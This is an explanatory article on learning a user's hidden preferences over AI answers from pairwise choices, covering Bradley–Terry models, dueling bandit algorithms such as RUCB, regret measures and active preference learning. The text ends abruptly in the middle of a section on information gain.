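# Learning a user's hidden preferences over AI answers from pairwise choices: dueling bandits, active questioning and their limits

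## How a choice between two answers can reveal a hidden preference

Preference learning from pairwise choices is a way to learn what people like by showing them two things at a time and recording which one they pick. Psychologists and market researchers used it long before chatbots existed. In the chatbot version, a large language model writes two answers to the same question, the user picks the better one, and software uses the pick to estimate what that user would like next time.

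Two families of methods decide which pair of answers to show. Dueling bandits are a type of bandit algorithm, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A bandit algorithm repeatedly tries options, called arms, while collecting as much reward as it can. The dueling version learns only from comparisons between two arms. Active preference learning focuses on finding the pair that should reveal the most about the user.

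Suppose a student asks a chatbot to explain standard deviation. It can open with the formula, work through a small set of numbers, or reply with a guiding question. A student who has never thought about teaching styles can't say which they want, but can usually pick one when shown two of the answers side by side.

### Why ask for a choice

The system could ask for ratings instead, but people use rating scales inconsistently, although in principle two ratings carry more information than a choice. A score from 0 to 100 has about a hundred possible values, a choice has two, and the choice can be worked out from the scores. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave 100 people each of seven tasks, such as guessing ages from photographs or distances between cities. Some people entered numbers and others picked the larger of two. When the researchers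 converted the numbers into choices, these contained more errors than the direct choices in all seven tasks (46% against 17% for city distances). The numbers also took longer to collect. People evidently don't compare two things by scoring each one in their heads and subtracting.

But five of those seven tasks have a right answer. The gap in error rates is smaller in the two that are matters of opinion, at 31% against 29% for product taglines and 27% against 22% for the relevance of image search results. In these two tasks, "error" meant that people disagreed, which isn't a mistake in a matter of personal taste.

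*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies judgments closer to matters of taste. Fifteen experts, five for each type of painting, judged 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing them and by rating them. The experts' rankings agreed more when they compared paintings (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they rated them (0.697). The researchers still needed the ratings because a comparison doesn't show whether either option is good, so a user who picks answer A over answer B may think both are bad.

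Showing two answers together may also change what people look at. In an experiment in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored pairs of AI answers side by side, and the resulting order was inconsistent with separately collected scores in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper's explanation is that annotators attend to different qualities when they see both answers at once. If so, comparisons and ratings differ in which qualities they reflect, not only in how noisy they are.

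Written instructions are the other alternative, and at their best they work better than any other method. A user can type "Under 100 words, no bullet points" in a few seconds, while learning the same preferences from choices might take dozens of comparisons. But the user has to know what they want and find the words for it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who first scored how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. The stated priorities corresponded to other people's impressions of the models, but did little to predict which measurable features, such as length or formatting, the person would reward. Concrete requests were better predictors, as people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings.

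People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users ranked urgency and effort almost equally as reasons for wanting AI help, with urgency first (average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18). Effort was the strongest driver of their actual choices, but urgency had almost no correlation with them.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared choices with written instructions. Their 267 participants made 13 choices, each between two lotteries, and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. An agent given the 13 choices predicted 74% of each person's later choices, compared with 71% for an agent given the instructions and 65% for an agent given no information about the person. Two well-selected choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. When the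 AI wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%, so instructions can convey these preferences, but people have difficulty writing them.

Lotteries are an easy case, however, because a standard economic model that describes a person only by their attitude to risk predicted 75% of the choices. Taste in answers surely depends on more than one attitude, so two choices may not predict it as well. Even with lotteries, the instructions predicted more accurately than the choices for 28% of participants.

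A system can also ask the user open questions and infer the preference from the replies, as in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). A reply in words can give far more information than a choice between two answers. Comparisons are still useful when the user can recognise a good answer but can't describe one.

### From utilities to choices

To learn from picks, a system needs an account of where picks come from. The usual one is that the user attaches a number to every answer, higher for better, which nobody observes. This number is the answer's latent utility, written u. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the gap between two utilities into a chance:

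P(user picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u(A) − u(B))))

If the gap is zero the pick is a coin toss, and as the gap grows the chance approaches certainty. The noise parameter β sets how fast. Suppose answers A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, A beats B 73% of the time and beats C 88% of the time. With β = 3, A would beat B 95% of the time. (Some authors, Shah and colleagues among them, divide by a noise parameter instead of multiplying, so that a larger value means a less reliable user.)

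The formula depends only on the difference between the two answers' utilities, so adding 10 to every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Doubling every utility and halving β also leaves them unchanged. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish a user with weak preferences who chooses consistently from one with strong preferences who chooses more randomly, which is why researchers usually fix β in advance.

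So far each answer has its own unrelated number, and a pick between A and B would be no help with an answer the model writes tomorrow. The remedy is to describe every answer by a feature vector, a list of numbers, and to let utility be a weighted sum of them:

u(x) = θ · x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

Here x holds the answer's features and θ holds the user's weights, which are the hidden preference. Suppose the first feature is 1 if the answer contains a worked example, and the second is 1 if the answer is long. A user with weights (2, −1) likes examples and mildly dislikes length. Answer A, short with an example, has features (1, 0) and utility 2. Answer B, long with an example, has utility 1. Answer C, short with no example, has utility 0. These are the same three utilities as before, but now the system can also score an answer it has not shown the user. Answer D, long with no example, has utility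 −1, and the system can predict that the user would choose A over D 95% of the time.

Features can describe both the answer itself and how it matches the question. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) builds its features from a teaching style and a question together. The same fixed weights can then favour a proof for a definition and numbered steps for a calculation.

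### From choices back to weights

The system sees the picks and wants the weights, so it has to run the model backwards. Maximum likelihood is the standard way. Take some trial weights, calculate the chance they give to each pick the user actually made, and multiply these chances together. The best estimate is the set of weights with the largest product. In practice the software adds up logarithms, which has the same maximum:

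log-likelihood(θ) = Σ log P(recorded pick, given θ)

With the linear utility above, the probability of each choice depends only on θ and the difference between the two feature vectors. Estimating θ is therefore ordinary logistic regression with those differences as inputs. This is easy because the log-likelihood has no local maxima below the global one where a search could get stuck.

Suppose a user sees four pairs of answers that differ only in whether the answer has a worked example, and picks the example three times. With β = 1, the weight that best fits these choices is ln 3, or about 1.1, because it makes the chance of picking the example 75%. If the user picks the example all four times, a larger weight always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit, even though four picks can't justify such a strong preference.

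The usual fix is to start with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible weights before any pick, and to update it after each pick. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the posterior is approximated by another bell curve, as in Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*. If the user picks the answer with examples three times out of four, the estimated weight is 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. There is then roughly a one-in-four chance that the user really prefers answers without examples.

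### What a bad pair costs

While the system is learning, the user has to read what it shows. Regret measures the loss against the user's best option. Strong regret adds up the shortfall of both answers, and weak regret counts only the shortfall of the better one. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0:

| Pair shown | Chance the user picks the first | Strong regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 73% | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |
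| A and C | 88% | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 |
| B and C | 73% | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 |

The terms go back to *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, who wanted a way to learn where payoffs have no natural scale, such as the taste of food or the perceived quality of search results. They measured each option's shortfall as the best option's chance of beating it, minus 50%, and added the two shortfalls, so the regret of B with C would be 0.23 + 0.38 = 0.61. The later *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret* (2017) takes the average of the two utility shortfalls, and *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) uses "strong regret" for the larger one. With the utilities in the table, the strong regret of B with C is 3 as a sum, 1.5 as an average and 2 as the larger shortfall, so regret figures from different papers are rarely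 comparable.

Weak regret suits a user who can discard the worse answer at a glance. Strong regret is the fairer measure if reading that answer takes effort. However, strong regret reaches zero only when the system compares the best answer with itself, and showing a user two copies of one answer would be absurd. Puech and colleagues require two different answers, so even a system that knew this user perfectly would incur a strong regret of 1 for every comparison in the example.

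### Choosing the next pair

Suppose the system starts with B and C, and the user picks B. The system could then treat B as the favourite and never try A. This is exploitation without exploration, because the system shows only what already looks good and never shows an option in order to learn. The opposite mistake is to keep testing C long after the user has rejected it. Yue and colleagues explored first and then committed. They ran contests until one option was the winner with high confidence, then showed only that option. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that a scheme of this kind requires the number of rounds in advance. That number is rarely available for a chatbot, since the user may leave after three questions.

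Optimistic choice mixes the two from the start by giving little-tried options the benefit of the doubt. In the ordinary bandit problem, where each arm returns a score of its own, the upper confidence bound of an arm is

average result so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the system has tried that arm. The system picks the arm with the highest total. After ten rounds, a style that succeeded in 6 of 8 tries scores 0.75 + 0.76 = 1.51, and a style that succeeded in 1 of 2 scores 0.50 + 1.52 = 2.02, so the second gets another try. If it is a poor style, a few more failures will pull down both its average and its bonus. In a duel a raw success rate is misleading, because it depends on the opponent. A system with features can apply the optimism to the weights instead. It keeps a confidence set, meaning all the weight vectors still compatible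 with the picks, and credits each answer with the highest utility that any vector in the set would give it.

Thompson sampling gets a similar effect through randomness. The system draws one set of weights at random from the posterior and shows the answer that would be best if those weights were correct. It can draw twice to choose a pair of answers. For the user who picked the worked example three times out of four, about three draws in four would favour another example and the fourth would favour an answer without one. As picks accumulate, the posterior narrows, so the draws become more alike and the system experiments less. According to the Stanford course, nobody has to set the amount of exploration by hand. However, the posterior has to be about right, and a system with an overconfident prior will stop exploring too early.

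The best pair to show also depends on what the system is for. A chatbot that has to be useful while it learns needs low regret, a measure that counts every poor answer it gives along the way. A short set-up quiz needs best-arm identification, which means finding the best option in as few comparisons as possible and then stopping. As Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain, regret depends on which options the system shows, whereas best-arm identification counts every comparison equally. The quiz designer also has to decide how often the result may be wrong, and can reduce the number of comparisons by accepting an option that is nearly the best.

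A system that will face new questions also needs an accurate estimate of the whole preference. Comparing B with C is useful for this, even though the pair has the highest regret in the table and does not help find the best of the three once A is the clear winner. B has a worked example and is long, while C has neither property, so the user's choice between them reveals how they trade a worked example against extra length.

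### How little one choice reveals

A pick between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and singling out one of 20 equally likely answers takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Five picks might therefore be enough if each one could halve the remaining candidates. But when the answers are unrelated, each comparison rules out at most one of them, so finding the best of 20 takes at least 19 comparisons, even if the user is perfectly consistent.

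Real users don't always pick the answer they prefer. Suppose the system has no idea which of two answers is better, and the user will pick the better one 73% of the time. The system then considers both picks equally likely, so its uncertainty about the outcome is one bit. Even if it knew which answer was better, 0.84 bits would remain because of the user's inconsistency. The pick therefore provides about 0.16 bits of information about the user's preference. If no pair does better than that, collecting 4.3 bits takes at least 27 comparisons. If the user instead picked the better answer 88% of the time, each pick would provide up to 0.47 bits. The system learns most from pairs where it can't predict the pick but the user chooses consistently.

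In the ratings from real users that Chen and colleagues analysed, people differed in stable ways, particularly over length. But with a median of only six conversations per person, the estimates of individual weights were very imprecise. Adding personal information improved the prediction of later choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of people in general.

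Assuming the Bradley–Terry formula saves few comparisons, even though it imposes so much order on the picks. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, proved that when every pick has some real chance of going either way, assuming the formula reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, compared with assuming nothing about the chances. The formula specifies how the gap between two utilities becomes a probability, but it doesn't relate the 20 utilities to one another.

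Features shared between answers can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed to rank them. Twenty unrelated answers can be ordered in 20! ways, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and identifying one order takes about 61 bits. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, place each option at a known point in a space of d features and assume that people prefer options closer to their own ideal point. With two features, their counting formula leaves only 17,006 possible orders of 20 answers, or about 14 bits. If the user makes no mistakes, their method ranks n options with a number of comparisons proportional to d log n, instead of n log n.

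The saving depends on choosing each pair based on the earlier picks. Their algorithm skips any comparison whose result can already be inferred, which is most of them. Drawing pairs at random loses nearly all of the saving. By their bound, comparing a random half of the 190 possible pairs would settle the order of those 20 answers at most a quarter of the time. Features also help only if they include what the user cares about. If tone matters to a user and no feature measures it, more picks won't reveal that preference.

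The second source of help is other people's choices. If most earlier students picked worked examples, a system can start by expecting a new student to prefer them too, and use its few comparisons to find out where this student differs. The earlier picks supply the Bayesian prior. But if the student has unusual tastes, the system's estimate starts further from the truth than it would with no prior, and the system must use some of the student's picks to correct it.

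### What the method takes for granted

All of this assumes that the user has one utility, a single number, for each answer, and that these numbers determine every choice. The assumption fails for a user whose standard changes from one situation to the next.

The utility also has to stay fixed while the system learns it, because otherwise the user's early choices would be evidence about a preference they no longer have. Yue and colleagues assume that the chance of one option beating another never changes, and Puech and colleagues hold each user's weights constant for a session.

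The picks must also reflect the user's utility, with only random errors. Those errors average out over many comparisons, but a habit of picking the answer on the left does not, unless the system varies the positions. A user with no preference still produces picks, and the software will fit those too.

Finally, the method assumes that the answer with the highest utility is the right one to serve. The likelihood can't be used to test this assumption, because the only data are the student's choices. The student may choose the smoother explanation every time, and the system may learn that preference exactly, but the student may still be unable to calculate a standard deviation in the exam.

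## The first dueling bandits: choosing a search ranking from users' choices

The first dueling bandits chose between ways of ordering search results. A search engine uses a ranker, a function that scores documents against a query and lists the highest-scoring ones first. In an example from Yue and colleagues, a company installs an intranet search engine with several built-in rankers and has to find out which one works best on its own documents. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, object that paying people to judge which documents are relevant is expensive, and that such judgments ignore who is searching and why. Clicks are free, but people tend to click on results near the top of the page whether or not those results are relevant.

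Interleaving, a technique from earlier work by Filip Radlinski and colleagues, mixes the results of two rankers into one list and uses clicks to compare them. In a common version, a coin toss decides which ranker goes first for each pair of places on the page, and each ranker then adds its best result that isn't yet on the list. If the visitor clicks on more of ranker A's results than ranker B's, A wins the duel. Both rankers get a fair share of the top places, so neither gains an advantage from position. The visitor sees an ordinary page of results and needn't know about the comparison.

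Yue and Joachims considered infinitely many rankers, each defined by its weights on document features. Their algorithm keeps one set of weights, tries a small random change, and adopts the change if it wins the duel. They proved that the total regret after T searches grows no faster than T^(3/4), so the bound on average regret per search halves each time the number of searches grows 16-fold. They tested the algorithm on Microsoft search data with 367 features, but used a formula to simulate the visitors' choices.

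This version still assumes a hidden utility for every set of weights. Yue and colleagues studied a simpler problem at the same time, the K-armed dueling bandit, in which the system chooses from a fixed number of rankers, K. This problem does not require assuming a utility.

### A table of win rates

All that matters in the K-armed problem is how often each ranker beats each other one. These chances form the preference matrix, a table whose entry p(i, j) is the chance that ranker i beats ranker j. The entries p(i, j) and p(j, i) add up to 1, and a ranker has an even chance against itself. With 20 rankers, the system has 190 separate chances to learn about. Here is a table for three rankers:

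| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| B wins | 49% | 50% | 95% |
| C wins | 49% | 5% | 50% |

No set of utilities can produce this table. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's equal win rates against B and C would mean that B and C have the same utility. B would then beat C half the time, not 95% of the time.

Even so, every visitor counted in the table can be consistent, with a utility for each ranker, although the crowd as a whole has no such utilities. Suppose 51% of visitors like A best, then B, then C. Another 44% prefer B, then C, then A, and the remaining 5% prefer C, then B, then A. These shares give exactly the win rates above.

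Yue and colleagues ruled out such tables by making two assumptions. The first is that the rankers have an order from best to worst. The second is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. This second condition, called strong stochastic transitivity, always holds in the Bradley–Terry model. It would require A to beat C at least 95% of the time in the table.

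### Which ranker is the best?

Without utilities, "best" can mean several things. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option more than half the time. Here that is A, although only by 51% to 49%. An option's Borda score is its average chance of winning against the others. The scores are 0.51 for A, 0.72 for B and 0.27 for C, so B is the best by this measure. An option's Copeland score is the number of other options it beats, which is 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A Copeland winner is an option with the highest score. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the only Copeland winner.

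In *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013), Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues argue for the Condorcet winner. They reason that users would choose it over the Borda winner in a direct comparison, so its results against other rankers don't matter. They add that finding the Borda winner takes no special method, because the system can give each ranker random opponents and treat a win as the reward in an ordinary bandit problem.

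The first argument is weak when the majority is this small. If the company switched from B to A, 51% of visitors would get their favourite and 49% would get their last choice, whereas nobody ranks B last. But the Borda score also has a weakness, because it depends on which other rankers are in the set. If the company removed C, which only 5% of visitors favour, B's score would fall from 0.72 to 0.49 and A would have the higher score.

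A Condorcet winner may not exist. Suppose a third of visitors prefer A, then B, then C. Another third prefer B, then C, then A, and the last third prefer C, then A, then B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 67% of the time. Each ranker beats one other and has a Borda score of 0.5, so there is no single winner under any of the three definitions.

Cycles like this are common among real rankers, but they don't always prevent one ranker from beating all the others. Zoghi and colleagues built 64 rankers from a public data set, each using a single feature such as PageRank, and estimated every win rate from 4,000 simulated interleaved comparisons. More than 97% of the smaller sets they took from these 64 had a Condorcet winner, whatever the size of the set, but a complete order from best to worst quickly became rare as the sets grew.

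In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) found other realistic cases in which the chance that there is a Condorcet winner falls rapidly as the number of rankers grows. An algorithm that relies on a Condorcet winner may never reach a decision if there isn't one, so the researchers look for a Copeland winner instead. A Copeland winner always exists, although several options can tie for it.

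### Relative Upper Confidence Bound

Relative Upper Confidence Bound, or RUCB, is the algorithm that Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues designed to find a Condorcet winner. It applies the optimism of ordinary upper confidence bounds to win rates between pairs. For every two rankers i and j, it computes

u(i, j) = w(i, j) / n(i, j) + √(α ln t / n(i, j))

where w(i, j) is the number of duels that i has won against j, n(i, j) is the number of duels between them, and t is the number of the current round. The first term is i's win rate so far, and the second is the bonus for pairs that have rarely met. The designer sets α, which has to be more than ½, and a larger value means more exploration. A ranker's value against itself is always ½, and two rankers that have never met get a value well above ½. Each round then has three steps:

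1. Pick a champion. Any ranker whose u is at least ½ against every other ranker could still be the Condorcet winner, and the algorithm picks one of these at random.
2. Pick a challenger, which is the ranker with the highest u against the champion.
3. Run the duel and record the result.

Suppose α is 0.51, as in the researchers' experiments. In round 1 no ranker has any results, so any of them can be the champion. Say A faces B and wins. In round 2 the bonus for this pair is √(0.51 × 0.69 / 1) = 0.59. A's value against B is 1 + 0.59 = 1.59, and B's value against A is 0 + 0.59 = 0.59, so one defeat doesn't rule B out. If B is now randomly chosen as champion, C becomes the challenger, because B and C have never met. Say B wins. In round 3 the bonus for both pairs has grown to 0.75, and all three rankers can still be champion. If A is chosen, the challenger is again C, the only opponent A hasn't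 faced.

After 100 duels, the results might look like this:

| Pair | Duels won | Bonus | u of the first against the second | u of the second against the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 36 and 14 | 0.217 | 0.937 | 0.497 |
| A and C | 26 and 4 | 0.280 | 1.147 | 0.413 |
| B and C | 14 and 6 | 0.343 | 1.043 | 0.643 |

B and C both have values below ½ against A, so only A can be champion. A's value against itself is ½, which is higher than B's 0.497 and C's 0.413, so A is also its own challenger. The search engine then shows A's results unmixed. Such a page provides no new information, but the bonus keeps growing slowly with ln t. In round 116, B's value against A passes ½, so B gets another duel.

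The algorithm resolves uncertainty in a ranker's favor when choosing a possible champion, then in every challenger's favor when choosing an opponent for that champion. It therefore shows a ranker alone only when it has good evidence that no other ranker is better.

Double Thompson Sampling, which Huasen Wu and Xin Liu proposed in 2016, replaces most of this optimism with random draws. It keeps a posterior over the win rate for each pair of rankers, draws one win rate from each posterior, and picks the ranker that beats the most others. It then draws again to find that ranker's strongest challenger. It uses confidence bounds to exclude rankers that have already clearly lost. With the results in the table and a uniform prior, B would beat A in fewer than one draw in a thousand, so this method would rarely test B again, whereas RUCB is about to do so.

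Both methods keep records for every pair, which becomes inefficient with many rankers. *Optimizing Ranking Systems Online as Bandits* (Li, 2021) describes a method that splits a large set of rankers into small batches and uses Thompson sampling within each batch. In experiments on three large data sets, the method outperformed the best existing ones.

### How fast regret grows

The main theoretical result for these algorithms is that regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, t. Let Δ be the margin above 50% by which the Condorcet winner beats a given ranker. Zoghi and colleagues proved that, after a start-up period, RUCB is very likely to compare that ranker with the winner at most 4α ln t / Δ² times. The same limit applies to comparisons between two losing rankers, with Δ set to the smaller of their margins.

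Because the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of searches, going from a thousand searches to a million only doubles it. The margin matters much more, since halving it quadruples the number of duels. Each duel then adds half as much regret, so the total regret doubles. Yue and colleagues had already proved that no algorithm can avoid logarithmic growth on every problem.

The start-up period can make the guarantee meaningless in practice. With three rankers, 95% confidence and α = 1, the researchers' formula gives a start-up period of 540 rounds. With α = 0.51, the value in their experiments, it gives about 10¹⁹⁸ rounds. Those experiments lasted at most 4.5 million simulated comparisons, so the theorem doesn't explain their good results. In 100 runs with 16, 32 and 64 rankers, RUCB ended with a fifth to a tenth of the regret of the best earlier method, and reached a higher accuracy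 in about a fifth of the time.

An earlier guarantee, for an algorithm called Beat the Mean, had a different problem: its bound grows with the seventh power of a number that measures how far the preference matrix departs from strong transitivity. For the set of 64 rankers, this number was 47.3, which multiplies the bound by more than 500 billion.

*Copeland Dueling Bandits* presents two algorithms that do not need a Condorcet winner. The first has a bound of the order of K² + K ln t, where K² dominates when there are many options. According to the paper, Microsoft's Bing ran 200 experiments at once on any given day. With 200 rankers, K ln t would equal K² only after about 10⁸⁷ comparisons. The second algorithm removes the K² term, with a bound of the order of K log K log t, but it may waste duels on finding out which of two poor rankers is better.

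All these results concern strong regret, which counts both options. *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret* shows that weak regret can stop growing. Its algorithm, Winner Stays, scores each option by its wins minus its losses and always compares the two options with the highest scores, breaking ties in favor of options from the previous duel. The winner of the first duel faces a third option, and these two keep meeting until one has a score of 2. The winner then faces a fourth option, and so on until every option has had a turn and a new round begins.

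The winner of each round starts the next with a larger lead, so it takes a longer and longer run of bad luck to displace the best option. The chance that the best option isn't leading at the start of a round falls geometrically with each round. Duels that include the best option add no weak regret, so the algorithm can keep exploring the others while the best option leads.

The total is constant over time but not necessarily small. The paper counts a loss of 1 whenever the best option isn't shown. With 20 options, if the better one in each pair wins at least 60% of the time, the proved limit is 30,500 losses. If it wins at least 73% of the time, the limit is about 3,100. These limits are for the worst case, and in the paper's simulations Winner Stays had much lower regret than existing algorithms. Weak regret makes sense for restaurant recommendations, where it is enough that the favourite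 is on the list. On an interleaved search page, the worse ranker supplies half the results, so strong regret is the better measure. For the version of Winner Stays designed for strong regret, the total again grows logarithmically.

### Why one person is not a search engine

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple estimate of what exploration costs. If the better option wins each duel with probability ½ + Δ, the chance that it wins no more than half of n duels is at most exp(−2nΔ²). Setting this to 5% gives

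n = ln 20 / (2Δ²) ≈ 1.5 / Δ²

| True preference | Duels that suffice at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 95 : 5 | 8 |
| 73 : 27 | 29 |
| 60 : 40 | 150 |
| 51 : 49 | about 15,000 |

These numbers are higher than necessary because the inequality has to hold for any margin. An exact calculation for the 60:40 preference gives about 65 duels. But these figures apply only to a single contest whose length the system fixes in advance. An algorithm that checks the score after every duel, in many contests at once, has more chances to be wrong and so needs stronger evidence. With 20 rankers, a million searches and the confidence intervals that Yue and colleagues use, settling a 60:40 preference takes about 2,000 duels.

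An intranet with 10,000 searches a day collects 150 duels in about 22 minutes. In a day and a half, it collects enough to identify the preferred ranking even when the preference is only 51:49. Few visitors will take part in more than a handful of duels, and all any visitor has to do is search. One person using a chatbot would have to read 300 answers to supply 150 duels, which would be enough to compare only one pair.

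Repeated duels are also less informative when they all come from one person. Hoeffding's inequality requires the duels to be independent. Different visitors can provide independent results, but someone who sees the same two answers again may remember the earlier choice and repeat it. A 60% win rate for A in a crowd can mean that six people in ten prefer A quite firmly, while for one person it would have to mean that their choice wavers.

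A search ranker can be reused on new queries, but an answer to one question is usually no use for the next. A chatbot can instead treat styles or whole models as the arms, since these apply to every question. This doesn't change the number of duels needed for each pair unless the options also share known features.

Recent work has reduced the number of duels needed in some cases. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) studies how many duels it takes to identify a Condorcet winner when nothing else is known about the preference matrix. One approach is to show that the winner beats every other option. In the table with the 51% win rates, this takes about 15,000 duels between A and B and another 15,000 between A and C. But eight duels between B and C are enough to show that C loses to B and so can't be the Condorcet winner.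 This makes the duels between A and C unnecessary, which cuts the total by about half.

The system doesn't know which opponent will expose a weak option, so it must use some duels to find one. A very strong opponent shortens the final test but may be hard to find. Saad and colleagues proved how many duels the best compromise between searching and testing takes, up to logarithmic factors, and gave an algorithm that achieves it. When there are many options and the permitted error rate is fixed, the total can be smaller than the bound for an earlier method by a factor as large as the number of options.

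The improvement is greatest when no utility explains the choices. When one does, as in the Bradley–Terry model, each of the other options loses most often to the best one, so the system gains nothing by looking for a different opponent. The older bound is then already the best possible.

### Limiting the harm from exploration

Exploration can worsen the results of a search engine that already works reasonably well. Li's BubbleRank algorithm deals with this risk by starting from the existing order and swapping only neighbouring results, so no result moves far from its original place while the system is learning.

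*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) limits the loss instead. Each option's score is its chance of beating the best available option, so the best option scores 0.5. The system has a trusted baseline, such as the ranker already in use. After every round, the system adds up the score of the better option in each pair shown so far, and this total must be at least a fixed share of what the baseline would have scored. If the baseline scores 0.4 each time and the share is 95%, the total after 100 rounds must be at least 38.

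Before showing a promising but uncertain pair, the algorithm works out how bad the pair could be. If the pair might break the limit, the algorithm instead shows the baseline with the option that should be most informative. Any pair that includes the baseline is safe because only the better option counts. Using a different option alongside the baseline lets the algorithm keep learning, since comparing the baseline with itself would reveal nothing.

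In simulations with 50 items, 10 features and a 95% limit, an algorithm without the constraint fell to 84% of the baseline's total and stayed below the limit for roughly the first 100 of 10,000 rounds. The conservative version never fell below 99%, but it had 1.39 times the regret of the unconstrained algorithm. Always showing the baseline produced 3.5 times the regret of the conservative version. In a second set of simulations, with more complicated utilities, the conservative version had 2.69 times the regret of the unconstrained algorithm.

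The guarantee has gaps that matter to a person reading answers. It doesn't limit how bad the worse option in a pair can be. It also applies to a running total, so a good start lets the system show some poor pairs later. And it relies on the Bradley–Terry model, so it doesn't cover preference matrices like the one with the 51% win rates.

### Getting the same result twice

Dueling bandits choose each pair based on earlier results, so a few chance outcomes at the start can lead two runs to compare different pairs, for example when someone repeats an experiment with new users. A successful algorithm makes this worse because it soon concentrates on the best options, and users' choices between them are close to random.

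Deb, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Dueling Bandits*, require two runs to show the same pair in every round, not just find the same winner, with a probability of at least 1 − ρ. The runs use the same internal random numbers but get their choices from separate samples of users. The researcher sets ρ, the permitted rate of disagreement.

Their algorithms achieve this by ignoring small differences. An algorithm collects results in batches and changes its choice of pairs only at the end of a batch. It then rounds each option's average win rate to a point on a grid, whose position is random but the same in both runs. If an option's average win rate is 0.612 in one run and 0.618 in the other, the two values will probably round to the same point, so that both runs eliminate the same options.

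This requires many more duels. When the preference matrix satisfies strong transitivity, the proved bound on regret is larger than an ordinary algorithm's by a factor of order K²/ρ², where K is the number of options and ρ is the permitted disagreement. For six options and a permitted disagreement of 25%, that factor is 576, ignoring constants and logarithms. Under weaker assumptions, K⁴ replaces K² and the factor is about 20,700. Nobody has yet proved that factors this large are unavoidable. In simulations with five options, the researchers had to plot six million rounds to show every run settling on the best option.

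They also tested the method on summaries. The language model Qwen3.8-27B summarised each of 30 Wikipedia articles in six styles, with a short and a long version for a five-year-old, a humanities student and an expert. Another copy of the model played a humanities student who prefers long summaries. It judged every pair of summaries of the same article 30 times, 15 times in each display order. The algorithms then learned from judgments drawn at random from this record.

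With ρ set at 0.25, at least 75% of paired runs were meant to agree, and 79.5% made exactly the same comparisons over 30,000 rounds. Without the rounding, only 29% did, and with an ordinary algorithm that updates after every duel, none did. The long summary for a humanities student was the Condorcet winner, but the instructions to the simulated user had more or less guaranteed that result, so the test shows that the procedure is repeatable, not that it can discover what a real reader likes. The 30,000 rounds also averaged 2,000 comparisons for each of the 15 pairs of styles, far more than any one reader would make.

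## AMPLe and CUPID: learning which qualities a user cares about

One user can't supply thousands of duels, so a system that serves only that user has to learn something that carries over from one answer to the next. AMPLe and CUPID both assume that a user weighs a few qualities against each other, such as accuracy, brevity or cost, and infer these priorities from the user's choices. AMPLe then adjusts what one language model writes to fit the priorities, while CUPID uses them to find which of many language models suits the user.

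### From robots to chatbots

Active preference learning came to chatbots from robotics. People often can't show a robot what they want, because it is hard to steer an arm with many joints or to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) instead showed people two possible movements and asked which they preferred. They modelled the utility of a movement as a weighted sum of its features, such as its speed and distance from obstacles, and the robot had to learn the weights.

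Their rule for choosing questions is called volume removal. The software starts with a probability for every possible set of weights. After each pick, it multiplies each probability by the chance of that pick under those weights, so the total shrinks. It then shows the pair expected to shrink the total most. If the first option has a chance p of winning, the expected reduction is 2p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. In a driving simulation, this method found the weights faster than methods that didn't actively choose their questions.

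But p is also 50% when the two options are the same. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that showing the same movement twice gets the highest possible score. It concluded that volume removal had worked in practice only because the software tended to stop at some other pair before finding this useless one. Even when the options differ, they can be too similar to tell apart. If a robot arm can reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, the question that best divides the range is whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

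Bıyık and colleagues used information gain instead:

information gain = H(pick) − average of H(pick, given the weights)

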